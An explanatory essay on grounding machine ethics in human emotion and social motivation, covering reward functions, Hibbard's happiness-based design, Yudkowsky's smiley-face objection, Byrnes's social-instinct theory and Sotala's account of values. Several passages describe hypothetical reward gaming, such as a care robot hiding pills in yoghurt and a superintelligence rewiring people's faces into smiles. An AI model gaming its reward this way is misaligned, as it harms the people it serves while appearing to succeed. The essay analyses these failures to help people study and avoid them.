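# Grounding machine ethics in human emotion and social motivation

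## What a machine needs before it can judge right and wrong

Machine ethics, a field shared between artificial intelligence and philosophy, studies how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. It took shape in the mid-2000s, and one of its standard cases comes from nursing. A robot looks after an elderly woman at home. At noon it reminds her to take a pill, and she refuses. She is of sound mind, and the pill makes her feel sick. The robot can press her to take it, call her doctor, or leave her alone.

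Even if the robot has every relevant fact, including what the drug does, the odds of a bad week if she skips a dose, and how upset she will be if it insists, it cannot decide what to do from those facts alone. A robot that puts her health first will insist, while one that puts her right to decide first will stop, even if they agree on every fact about her. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2022) treats such a robot's everyday questions (how often and how obtrusively to remind, when to tell the family) as conflicts between autonomy, privacy, physical health and the concerns of relatives.

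Asking people which values matter to them helps, up to a point. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, held interviews and focus groups with residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders about a robot that would fetch nursing-home residents for therapy. Participants put autonomy before care when considering a resident who refuses the robot's reminder. Earlier focus groups cited in the paper had also ranked autonomy first, except where safety was at risk, as it is with some medicines. Zhong and Schmiedel also describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which caregivers and medical staff reached similar decisions about refused medicine but disagreed about a bathroom camera that monitors residents for falls. The medical staff worried about dignity and wanted the filming to stop when the person asked, while the caregivers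 saw monitoring as part of their duty.

A robot could not safely copy whatever a good nurse does, because people seem to hold the two to different standards. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and Kunnari, 2023), 2,150 participants across four experiments read about a doctor ordering a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. They accepted forced medication more readily from a human nurse than from a robot. Vignettes like these measure what onlookers will tolerate, which may differ from what patients want.

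Each of these results is still only a fact. The finding that residents put autonomy first describes the residents, and the robot will act on it only if it already counts their wishes as worth respecting. David Hume pointed out in 1740 that no set of statements about how things are can by itself entail a statement about what anyone should do. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". To cross it, the robot needs an initial valuation, a judgement of good or bad that it holds before it learns or reasons its way to any other.

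### Writing values in and learning them

Some machines don't need values of their own. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, divides ethical agents into four types. An *ethical impact agent* has good or bad effects, as a digital watch does when it gets its owner to an appointment on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right sum. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* can do the same and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something), as normal adult humans do. Moor recommends the explicit agent as the target for research because it is interesting enough to matter but not so ambitious that it might never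 exist.

A care robot with a fixed timer is at most an implicit agent, because its designer chose how often it reminds patients. An explicit agent would have to choose that itself for each patient.

Designers have two broad ways to equip a machine for moral judgement. The top-down approach is to write principles into the software and have it derive what to do in each case. Misselhorn lists the difficulties: abstract principles are far removed from particular cases, an action's consequences extend without limit in space and time, and the program has to sort relevant information from irrelevant. The bottom-up approach is to let the machine learn moral behaviour from examples, training or something like a human upbringing. Misselhorn worries that nobody can say when the machine has learned enough, predict how it will develop, or reconstruct how it reached a decision, and she would keep these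 systems in the laboratory. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) instead argues for building moral machines bottom-up, with close attention to the human practices they will join. Language models, which learn much of their behaviour from human writing and human ratings, are now in general use, so it is too late to keep all such systems in the laboratory.

A machine that learns still needs a first valuation, as an early elder-care program called EthEl shows. EthEl combined the two approaches. Its makers rated each option from −2 to +2 by how far it violated or satisfied each of three duties (to avoid harm, to do good, to respect autonomy). A learning algorithm then derived a rule from four cases on which ethicists agreed: the program should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or forfeit a great deal of good.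 The rule matched the ethicists' answers in the 14 remaining cases of that type, and its makers believed nobody had stated it before. But the duties, the scale and the right answers in the four cases all came from people.

### Reward and value

The same dependence appears in numerical form in reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, tries actions and shifts towards those that bring it a higher score. The designer supplies the *reward function*, the rule that turns what happens to the agent into that score. The agent learns a *value function* from experience, which estimates how much future reward a situation leads to.

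Suppose the designer gives the care robot 10 points for each dose the patient swallows and takes off 4 points each time the robot upsets her. Over several weeks, when she refuses her noon pill and the robot insists, she swallows it angrily and then takes her evening dose on only one day in ten. When the robot accepts her refusal, she takes the evening dose on nine days in ten, without fuss. The evening is therefore worth an average of 1 point after the robot insists and 9 points after it accepts her refusal. These two averages are part of the robot's value function.

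To choose at noon, the robot has to weigh points now against points later. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard sum: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the robot would insist, since 6 points beat none. As γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more far-sighted. With γ = 0.9, and the day ending after the evening dose, the choice looks like this:

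| Action at noon | Reward at noon | Value of the evening that follows | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the refusal stand | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Insist, if upsetting her costs 4 | 6 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Insist, if upsetting her costs 1 | 9 | 1 | 9.9 |

The robot waits when the penalty is 4 points and insists when it is 1, switching at 2.8. It can learn the 1 and the 9 by watching the patient. It cannot learn from her behaviour whether the right penalty is above or below 2.8, because a robot with either setting would see the same patterns. If the designer sets every reward to zero, every value is also zero, and the robot has no basis for preferring one action to another, even if it knows a great deal about its patient.

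Perhaps the robot could infer the penalty for upsetting a patient by watching how often nurses give way and working back to what they seem to care about. Methods of this kind exist, but they would only teach the robot what nurses care about, and something must still make it care about the same things. The designer has replaced a fixed penalty of 4 with the instruction to want what nurses want, which may well be a better initial valuation but is still one the designer had to choose.

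Animals have no designer to specify their rewards. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that biologists ultimately credit evolution with the sources of motivation, and that some theories derive reward from homeostasis, the process of keeping internal states such as energy within the range a body needs to function. For example, hunger feels bad to a newborn even before it has learned anything about food.

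Stenseke stages an argument between a sceptic and a robot-builder about whether rewards of this bodily sort would be enough to make a machine moral. The sceptic holds that people know it is bad to punch someone partly because they have felt pain themselves. The builder offers to fit a robot with damage sensors, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm and mechanical fists, and let it find out what happens when it punches people. The builder is right that this robot would learn to avoid something, but it would learn only to avoid punching people who punch back. If it punched a frail patient who could not hit back, its sensors would register no damage, and it would have no reason to stop. Learning from damage to itself would make the robot prudent, but for anything like morality, some of its reward has to depend on how other people fare.

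### Feeling as the source of moral judgement

Feelings guide people's behavior much as the reward function guides the robot's. Psychologists use *affect* for the pleasant or unpleasant quality of a feeling, and *appraisal* for the evaluation of an event (as a loss, a threat or an injustice) that produces an emotion. A nurse whose patient pushes the pill away may feel worried if she appraises the refusal as a danger to the patient, or irritated if she appraises it as a slight to herself. *Moral emotions*, such as guilt, indignation and compassion, are those that involve appraisals of how others are faring or how people ought to treat one another. If a colleague held the patient down and forced the pill into the patient's mouth, the nurse would probably feel indignant before she could name a principle he had broken.

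The ethicist Wendell Wallach (2007) suggests that the whole emotional system may be the framework on which human reasoning developed. People constantly form and revise likes and dislikes, which shape what they think is worth considering in a hard decision. On this view, emotions also store values.

The philosophical version of the idea is much older. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that moral judgements move people to act, that reason alone does not, and that moral judgements therefore cannot come from reason alone. He wrote that readers who examine a wilful murder will find motives, passions and physical events, but will not find the wrongness until they look into themselves and notice a feeling of disapproval. Hume thought such feelings come largely from sympathy, which passes emotion from one person to another. He also saw that sympathy favours those close by, and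 held that people correct for this by judging from a more general point of view.

Adam Smith gave a different account of the mechanism in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He argued that because nobody can directly feel another person's pain, we sympathize by imagining ourselves in the other's place. We approve of someone's reaction when we find that we would feel much the same in their situation. We judge our own conduct by asking how an impartial spectator would feel about it. On Smith's account, the nurse who wonders whether she pressed her patient too hard is imagining how a fair-minded bystander would see her conduct.

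Part of Hume's view survives in the standard philosophical theory of action. Misselhorn explains that, on this theory, a reason for acting combines a belief with a pro-attitude, such as a desire. Moor accepts that robots without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs, and proposes to compensate with a database of those needs and the behaviour that reveals them. The database would give a care robot accurate beliefs about its patient, but not the pro-attitude it also needs to have a reason to act. Misselhorn thinks a machine could have states that play the same role as desires without conscious feeling, and a reward function seems a plausible candidate. She is more doubtful about moral emotions, which she thinks involve consciousness. If she is right, a machine might still use the valuations that human feelings contain without having the feelings.

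Immanuel Kant held that moral requirements bind any rational being, whatever it feels. If he was right, a machine that reasoned well enough could discover them unaided, and the search for a first valuation would be less pressing. A reinforcement learner would still be a poor candidate for this, because a sound proof that coercion is wrong does not change its score unless the reward function already gives weight to such proofs. Hume's is-ought gap also applies to his and Smith's descriptions of how people come to judge. Widespread disgust at a practice does not make it wrong, and people have felt disgust at plenty of harmless things. A designer who takes a machine's first values from human emotion therefore needs some way to correct them later.

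Human emotional reactions might be a better source of first values than a designer's guess at 4 points or 1, and so might social motives such as sympathy and the wish for approval. These values are also hard to write down. The care robot's reward function already has a loophole, since a robot that crushed the pill into the patient's yoghurt would collect its 10 points without upsetting anyone.

A machine without moral sensitivity, the ability to notice that a situation has morally relevant features, would never apply its values to most decisions, because most are not labelled as dilemmas the way the nursing case is. Misselhorn's smallest example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a ladybird in its path. The ordinary model cannot treat the ladybird differently from a crumb, but researchers have tried to give a prototype an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account.

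## Why starting values are hard to write down

A designer who catches the care robot crushing pills into yoghurt can add a rule against it, then another against whatever the robot tries next. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard expected this to fail with very intelligent machines. He argued that laws are always ambiguous and that a clever enough machine would search them for loopholes, as a lawyer does. He wanted to build a feeling about people into the machines instead.

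### Human happiness as the first reward

Hibbard thought designers could choose a machine's basic emotion, since emotions do for people what a reward function does for a learning machine. He chose love for all humans, by which he meant wanting them to be happy and prosper.

Under the plan, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then use the result as the fixed reward function of a much more intelligent machine. That machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, so that it could work for that as well as their present mood. The designers of a care robot built this way would not have to decide whether upsetting its patient should lose it 4 points or 1, because the penalty would be based on her face and voice.

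Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might raise its score by letting unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) added that the machine should keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible score, so that a death could never raise the machine's score. He also replaced momentary happiness with long-term life satisfaction, to stop the machine from pandering to people.

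### The smiley-face objection

In a book chapter circulated in 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, asked what Hibbard's machine would do once it became very powerful. Its recogniser would have learned from examples of smiling people. If the recogniser also responded to tiny pictures of smiling faces, the easiest way for the machine to get a high score would be to manufacture them. Yudkowsky imagined a galaxy tiled with smiling faces the size of molecules.

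Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He had already answered a similar worry about smiling dolls by saying the machine would constantly relearn how to recognise people, just as people do.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, replied that noticing a difference between two things is much easier than sorting them the way someone else would want. A superintelligent machine could tell a molecular smiley from a smiling person, but its reward function might still count both as smiles. Suppose the training examples are three smiles, marked positive, and a set of frowns, cats, boats and cars, marked negative. The rules "a smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all of them. The examples include no molecular smileys, so they cannot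 favour one rule over the other. Yudkowsky says Hibbard finds the choice obvious because he is consulting his own values about what the machine should do.

An enormous number of rules could fit the same set of labelled examples. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures. A sorting rule labels each of them yes or no, so there are 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible rules. Each new labelled picture eliminates only half of the rules that remain. A program can learn from examples only because it favours some rules before it sees any data, and these may not be the rules its designer had in mind.

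Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on the Pentagon's, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. Yudkowsky never found an original source. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes a version with the weather reversed, which suggests the story is a legend. Still, real image classifiers do sometimes rely on the background in this way.

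Hibbard has turned out to be largely right about recognition itself, since image models now have little trouble telling a smiling person from a cartoon. That only partly answers Yudkowsky, because good results on ordinary photographs don't rule out unusual cases where the recogniser is wrong, and a machine that searches for high scores will look for those cases.

His second argument works even if the recogniser never makes a mistake. While the machine is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing people, so it seems to work well. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles.

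### Letting present people judge the future

Hibbard eventually accepted something close to this second argument. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that his machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but he now also considered it moot.

His replacement, which Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, sets out at length, changes who does the judging. In the flawed version, the machine predicts a possible future and asks how the people living in it would rate their lives, from 0 to 1. In the corrected version it asks the same people as they are now. The machine builds a model of each present person, lets that model explore a simulation of the future, and records its rating. With N people, the score of a future is

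score = (1/N) × Σ (rating that person *d*, as they are now, gives to *d*'s life in that future).

Suppose the care robot is choosing between looking after its patient well and operating on her brain so that everything pleases her. The ratings might look like this:

| Future | Rated by the patient as she would be then | Rated by the patient as she is now |
|---|---|---|
| The robot looks after her well | 0.8 | 0.8 |
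| The robot operates on her brain | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A robot that uses the first column of ratings will operate, but one that uses the second won't, because changing the patient later doesn't change what she thinks today.

*Superintelligence 21*, a guide to the chapter on value learning in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes a related distinction. A machine rewarded whenever someone says "friendly" will try to make people say the word as often as possible. If the machine instead treats the word as a clue to what the person values, it may even do things that it expects nobody to call friendly. Hibbard's first design used human happiness as the reward. In his second, people's reactions serve mainly as evidence of what they value.

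The correction depends on an accurate model of every person. Hibbard thought that only a powerful AI could learn human values accurately, but that it would already need those values to be safe. He therefore split the design into two systems. The first watches people and builds the model but never acts. It learns how people respond to an AI by observing many separate assistants, each of which talks to only one person, so that none of them learns enough about society to manipulate it. The second system uses the finished model to act.

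Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, says that this design is finitely computable but not practical to compute. He would also have the machine relearn people's values periodically, which raises the separate question of whether to lock values in or let them drift. But the correction removes the incentive he had overlooked, at least as long as the model of present people is right.

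### How well people know their own values

Hibbard's present-day judges are useful only if they have reasonably stable values to consult. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that human values are complicated and that people don't know their own values well.

They begin with a thought experiment about an all-powerful genie that will enforce one moral theory, literally, throughout the universe. If the theory requires maximising pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each reliving the same wonderful moment forever. If it requires minimising human suffering, the genie painlessly kills everyone. If it requires satisfying human desires, the genie could rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Most readers recoil from these worlds, which suggests that each theory leaves out something they care about. The genie's power makes the omissions catastrophic,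 but a much weaker machine can exploit the same kind of gap, as the robot with the yoghurt does.

They then cite a psychology experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), in which men saw photographs of two women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers put the photographs face down, handed over the chosen one, and asked for reasons. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give the man the rejected photograph instead. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's smile, though he had picked a solemn face.

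Muehlhauser and Helm also describe a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When researchers showed the word "walk" to only his right hemisphere, he got up and walked off. When they asked him why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. That answer came from his left hemisphere, which handled speech and had not been shown the word. Muehlhauser and Helm cite other studies in which moral judgements shifted with the smell of fresh bread, a faint bad smell or a feeling of being clean.

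This evidence is uneven. Later attempts to reproduce effects like those of smell and cleanliness have often failed. The photograph experiment is more reliable, but it tested a snap preference between strangers, and the men may not have had much of a preference to begin with. It would be more surprising if people could be misled about a strong preference, such as a parent's for their own child. The studies show fairly convincingly that people make up reasons for their choices, but they are weaker evidence that people are wrong about what matters most to them.

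According to Muehlhauser and Helm, at least two systems in the brain contribute to a choice. One repeats whatever has worked before, and the other predicts outcomes and compares them with goals. The two can disagree. The value a brain gives to an object also depends on where the person is looking and whether they think they own it. A designer who wanted to copy a person's values would have to decide which of these signals to copy.

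Hibbard cites the same photograph experiment but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He agrees that people cannot reduce their values to rules, but compares the problem to translation, where programs that learned from large samples of human language did better than programs built on linguists' rules. Perhaps machines could likewise learn values that nobody can state. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he called another of Muehlhauser's papers too pessimistic about this, since people are good at learning what others value.

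Muehlhauser and Helm argue that learning from cases is vulnerable to the tank problem, and that a superintelligent machine would create situations unlike any in its training. They prefer to aim for the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. For example, someone who craves cake but wishes she didn't would not want a machine to satisfy the craving. They admit they don't know which procedure should work out these values, whose values it should start from, or whether different people's values would converge.

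### A reward with nothing to attach to

Even if everyone agreed that a machine should find it unpleasant when a friend is sad, somebody would still have to write code that produces that reaction. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies how human brains produce such reactions. He thinks human social instincts could be a starting point for the reward function of a possible future kind of AI that learns the way a brain does.

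Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts life with almost no information and builds a model of the world from experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely specified by the genes and supplies innate drives. For example, one group of cells in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food rewarding, slowing growth and dulling pain.

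Hunger is comparatively easy to build in, because the body can measure its own energy supply. Social drives are harder. Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), uses the example of an acquaintance whose remark about politics implies that he is stupid. The same difficulty arises with a sad friend:

1. A newborn has no concept of a friend. Over several years, a child finds patterns in what she sees and hears, then patterns among those patterns.
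2. By the time she can think "my friend is sad", the thought corresponds to some group of neurons firing in her cortex. Which neurons they are depends on her own history.
3. A circuit in her steering subsystem ought to respond to this thought with an unpleasant feeling.
4. Her genes cannot have wired those particular neurons to the circuit, because the neurons had no such meaning until she learned it.
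5. She cannot simply learn the connection either. Learning needs a signal that marks the right answers, and nothing in the steering subsystem can yet tell when a friend is sad.

Byrnes calls this a *symbol grounding* problem. The learned concepts are the symbols, and the brain has to link some of them to the things in the world that its innate drives are about.

Goslings solve a simple version of this problem. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on an object it sees and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector in the steering subsystem fires at anything roughly mother-like and trains another circuit to recognise that object in detail. The training stops permanently after the critical period. This process nearly always picks out the mother, but goslings without her have become attached to boots and boxes. Their mistake is a small-scale example of what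 Yudkowsky feared from a smile detector, because the gosling's detector works in the surroundings it evolved for but can respond to objects such as boots in others.

Byrnes proposes a cleverer way for the brain to detect other people's feelings. Circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. One that predicts cringing, for example, might learn from a few blows to the stomach to respond to the thought "my stomach is getting punched". The thought "his stomach is getting punched" involves some of the same neurons, so it sets off the same circuit more weakly. This gives the steering subsystem some information about another person's feelings without any built-in concept of the other person. Someone else's pain can then lead to concern, or to satisfaction if that person is a rival.

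The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who presents the theory sympathetically in Asterisk, says that its details are far from validated. He cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The finding fits the idea that evolution stored many specific instructions in those regions, but other theories could accommodate it. Byrnes concedes that a critic could reject his starting assumption that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, in which case the puzzle would be much weaker.

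### Three ways to label an emotion

A designer of brain-like AI would be in a similar position to the genes. The designer has to write the reward function before training starts, but the concept of a sad person will form during training, somewhere inside the network, with no label for the reward function to read. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes compares three ways to supply that label.

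The option closest to biology is to give the AI emotions of its own. The steering code would have a record of each time it made the AI afraid, and a predictor could learn which of the AI's concepts go with fear. Because of the same overlap as in the punching example, the predictor would then apply the label to other people's fear too. The drawback is that the AI might need the full range of human emotions. Byrnes would like to leave out spite, for example, but he worries that an AI that lacks a major emotion may be unable to recognize it in others. He wonders whether very low levels of spite, perhaps only during training, would be enough.

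A second way is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The AI would watch many videos of people and form whatever concepts helped it predict them. Sadness would probably be one of these, because sad people behave differently. Engineers would then find the concept in the network and label it. They can inspect the network after it has learned, whereas genes are set before learning begins.

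Engineers could still label the wrong thing. If they searched for the network activity that distinguished sad care-home residents from cheerful ones, and most of the sad ones had been filmed alone in their rooms, they might find the network's concept of being alone rather than sadness. Byrnes worries about what happens after the labeling. If engineers keep updating the labels from new data, the AI's learning and new technology will eventually lead it into situations where the labels no longer match what the engineers meant. If they stop updating, the AI's concepts will keep changing and the old labels will lose their meaning.

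The last option is for engineers to build the emotion concepts by hand, but Byrnes suspects that this doesn't really make sense. Listing the emotions is easy, but a concept of sadness is useful only through its connections to tears, tones of voice, funerals, cancelled visits and much else, and the AI has to learn those connections.

He leans towards interpretability but isn't sure it will work. Any of the three would be easier if someone had a detailed account of how human emotions work, but nobody does. Once designers had their labels, they could attach rewards to them, such as the rewards for sympathy and approval that Byrnes favours, but they would still have to choose those rewards carefully. A perfect label for happiness would not have fixed Hibbard's first design, because the machine would still have gained by altering people.

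### Whether a body would be enough

Designers may not need to write in any starting values. In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, Cruz (2019) argues that genuinely intelligent machines will come to share human moral foundations because they will need bodies.

Cruz argues mainly against Bostrom, who holds that almost any final goal can be combined with a high level of intelligence. Cruz accepts this as a logical possibility, but he thinks it describes a calculating mind cut off from the world, and that real intelligence depends on a body and its surroundings. A leech, for instance, swims when it gets normal feedback from the water, but in a stripped-down laboratory preparation the nerve cells that drive swimming fire too slowly to produce it. Researchers in *embodied cognition* likewise study human thought as the joint product of brain, body and environment.

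A machine with a body would also share some basic human circumstances. Resources are limited, nobody flourishes fully without cooperation, and everyone relies on tools, knowledge and culture that others have built up. Cruz thinks human morality grew out of these conditions. He argues that machines living under them will therefore develop their own moral outlooks, which will probably vary no more than human ones do.

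The shared conditions do seem to force a machine to take other agents into account, but it could do so without wishing them well, as a chess player does with her opponent. Cruz himself lists conflict and deception among the ways two agents might settle the matter when they want the same thing. Stenseke's punching robot had a body too, and it would have learned to spare only those who could hit back.

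Creatures with similar bodies can evidently end up with quite different social motives. Byrnes observes that some psychopaths seem to have almost no desire for other people to like or admire them, even though they have human bodies and grow up in human cultures. Bonobos are close relatives of chimpanzees and also live in groups with limited resources, but Hibbard notes that they are much less violent towards outsiders. Habitat may explain part of this difference.

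Cruz could reply that he promises only the human range, and that psychopaths fall within it. That makes the promise less reassuring, especially for machines more powerful than any person. He also says that an intelligence too far outside human morality would not seem like intelligence to us. This risks making his conclusion true by definition, and a machine could do great harm even if we didn't consider it intelligent. Language models, which have no bodies, already do much of the work that people once thought required general intelligence.

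Some psychologists trace human compassion to the care of helpless infants. Cruz also concedes that engineers need not build machines that start out helpless. Machines might therefore lack this source of compassion, although he thinks his own three conditions are more fundamental.

Cruz's best example of an intelligence that fits into human society is the dog, which responds to people's emotions and follows their gaze. As he acknowledges, dogs became this way also through massive artificial selection, in which people kept and bred the animals that suited them. Having bodies and living with people was not enough. Wolves have much the same bodies as dogs, but a wolf raised in a family home does not grow up to behave like one.

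## Emotion as the form in which people store value

Dogs and wolves probably behave so differently because they find different things rewarding. A designer who wants a machine to begin with human values therefore needs to know what people find rewarding and how their brains keep track of it. Sotala (2016) proposed in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that human values are concepts that feel good or bad to think about, and that the feeling reflects how much reward the brain has come to expect from whatever the concept stands for. In reinforcement learning terms, the feeling encodes the brain's value function.

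Sotala wrote for designers of *value learners*, AI systems that would learn what humans value and act on it. He thought nobody had satisfactorily explained what such a system should look for.

### What preferences leave out

Economists usually describe what somebody wants as a set of preferences. Given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. If the preferences are consistent enough, an economist can sum them up in a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Real people's preferences aren't that consistent, but Sotala considers it a bigger problem that a preference only links a situation to a choice and leaves out everything that happened in between.

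In a psychological test called Less Is More, a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and receives the tray she does not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A machine that inferred their wishes from their pointing would conclude that they wanted fewer treats. Adults with conflicting desires pose a similar problem, such as a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants to stop wanting it.

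Black-box models of preferences are also little help when the world changes. American law used to give landowners everything above their land, with no definite limit. After the aeroplane arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946, since otherwise every flight across the country would trespass on countless properties. Sotala guesses that the law changed because landowners lost very little and travellers gained a great deal. A machine that had recorded only the old preference couldn't have worked this out, because it would have no information about what people liked about owning land.

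*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) writes a value as a pair ⟨o, v⟩, where o is an outcome and v is how the person would judge it if they encountered it. People can therefore have values about outcomes they have never thought of. A machine has evidence about only some of these pairs and has to infer the rest, which the paper calls the value generalization problem. Sotala wanted machines to do this the way a brain does.

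### The rewards that evolution would pick

Evolution favours animals that leave descendants, but no animal can observe its own lifetime success at this while deciding what to do next. It has to go by rewards it can feel, such as the taste of food. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a definition. Take an agent and a range of environments into which it might be born. Give it a reward function *r*, let it live out its life in one of those environments, learning as it goes, and write down everything that happens as a history *h*. A fitness function *F* then scores the history. The *optimal reward function* is

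r* = the *r* for which the average of F(h), taken over the environments, is highest.

The agent itself never sees F. It only tries to raise r.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. These corners changed from one lifetime to the next. The agent gained a point of fitness for each time step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and large positive rewards for the rare moments when the agent had just eaten.

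Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one made thirst unpleasant. The best penalty for thirst was 0.04, and agents with a much larger penalty spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

A second experiment put food in boxes. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of an agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function made opening boxes mildly rewarding anyway, so the agents practised during this "childhood" and were ready when the food arrived. Agents with fitness-based rewards had to start learning at step 10,000. Sotala uses this result to explain why people enjoy play and exploration even when nothing has ever rewarded them for it.

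The researchers could find these rewards because they had written F themselves and the worlds were tiny. For richer environments, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports only partial progress towards built-in rewards that work everywhere, and says the existing ones fail in characteristic ways. There is also a moral problem, because a reward function that is optimal in this sense is optimal for fitness. If spite helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce, the search would select a taste for spite as readily as a taste for play.

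### How a concept picks up a feeling

An agent can't learn the value of situations one at a time, because it never meets exactly the same situation twice. Sotala therefore expects brains to form concepts that group situations by the reward they lead to.

His evidence comes from an agent that DeepMind built in 2015 to play 49 Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, the agent's internal representations of two screens were close together if the screens had similar value, even when they looked quite different, and further apart if the screens looked alike but differed in value. This is suggestive, but DeepMind had trained the network only to predict value, and people also use concepts for other purposes.

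Emotional appraisals group situations in a similar way. A death and a birth can both cause sadness if the person appraises both as the loss of something precious. Sotala quotes the psychologists Ira Roseman and Craig Smith, who point out that this applies even to events that have never happened before. If people learn to clone themselves, a man who wants to but thinks he has lost the chance will feel sad.

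Once a concept exists, its value can spread to others. Sotala's example is a person who suffers an assault on a particular street and then feels fear at the thought of walking there. A standard update rule from reinforcement learning reproduces this:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the stored value of a situation, s′ is the next situation, r is the reward on the way there, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the stored value. Suppose α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. A woman walks from her front door to the corner and turns into the street, where a man attacks her. The attack counts as a reward of −10, so the value of the street falls from 0 to 0.5 × (−10) = −5. She never goes back, but over the next few days she replays the route in her mind, from the door to the corner to the street.

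| | Front door | Corner | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assault | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the assault | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| After going over the route once | 0 | −2.25 | −5 |
| After going over it twice | −1.01 | −3.38 | −5 |
| After going over it three times | −2.03 | −3.94 | −5 |

The corner now leads to something bad, so it becomes bad itself, and then so does the front door, where nothing bad has ever happened to her. If she goes on like this, the corner's value will approach −4.5 and the door's −4.05. One safe walk down the street would raise the street's value to −2.5, and a second would raise it to −1.25, but she avoids the street, so its value stays at −5. Sotala describes the same pattern in people with a fear of snakes, who begin by turning down trips to the zoo and end up anxious about any situation in which someone might invite them to one. Real fear is harder to reduce than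 in this calculation, because it often returns after it has faded.

*Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a fuller model along these lines, in which positive or negative feeling attaches to concepts and spreads between neighbouring ones. When a promised reward fails to arrive, brief anger first makes the promise more attractive, which is how the model explains teasing. The good feeling attached to whatever predicted the reward then fades.

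### Evidence that feelings carry value

People often judge an option by the immediate feeling it gives them, a habit psychologists call the *affect heuristic*. In one survey that Sotala cites, a representative sample of American adults gave their associations with nuclear power. How good or bad those associations felt predicted support for it, even after the researchers controlled for people's general worldview.

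A survey cannot show which came first, though. Someone who supports nuclear power for other reasons may come to feel warmly about it. A passage quoted in *Values, Valence, and Alignment* argues that believing something is good can, like a placebo, lead a person to experience it as good. On this account, the belief still motivates the person through feeling, but some of the affect attached to her concepts comes from what others have told her rather than from any reward.

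Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when researchers deplete the sodium in their bodies, they want it and like it. They start to want it even before they have tasted salt in the depleted state. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt reduced the activity of dopamine neurons below its resting level in rats with enough sodium, but made them fire even more strongly than sugar had in depleted rats. Sotala takes such changes as a sign that affect encodes a value function, because the value of salt depends on what the body needs.

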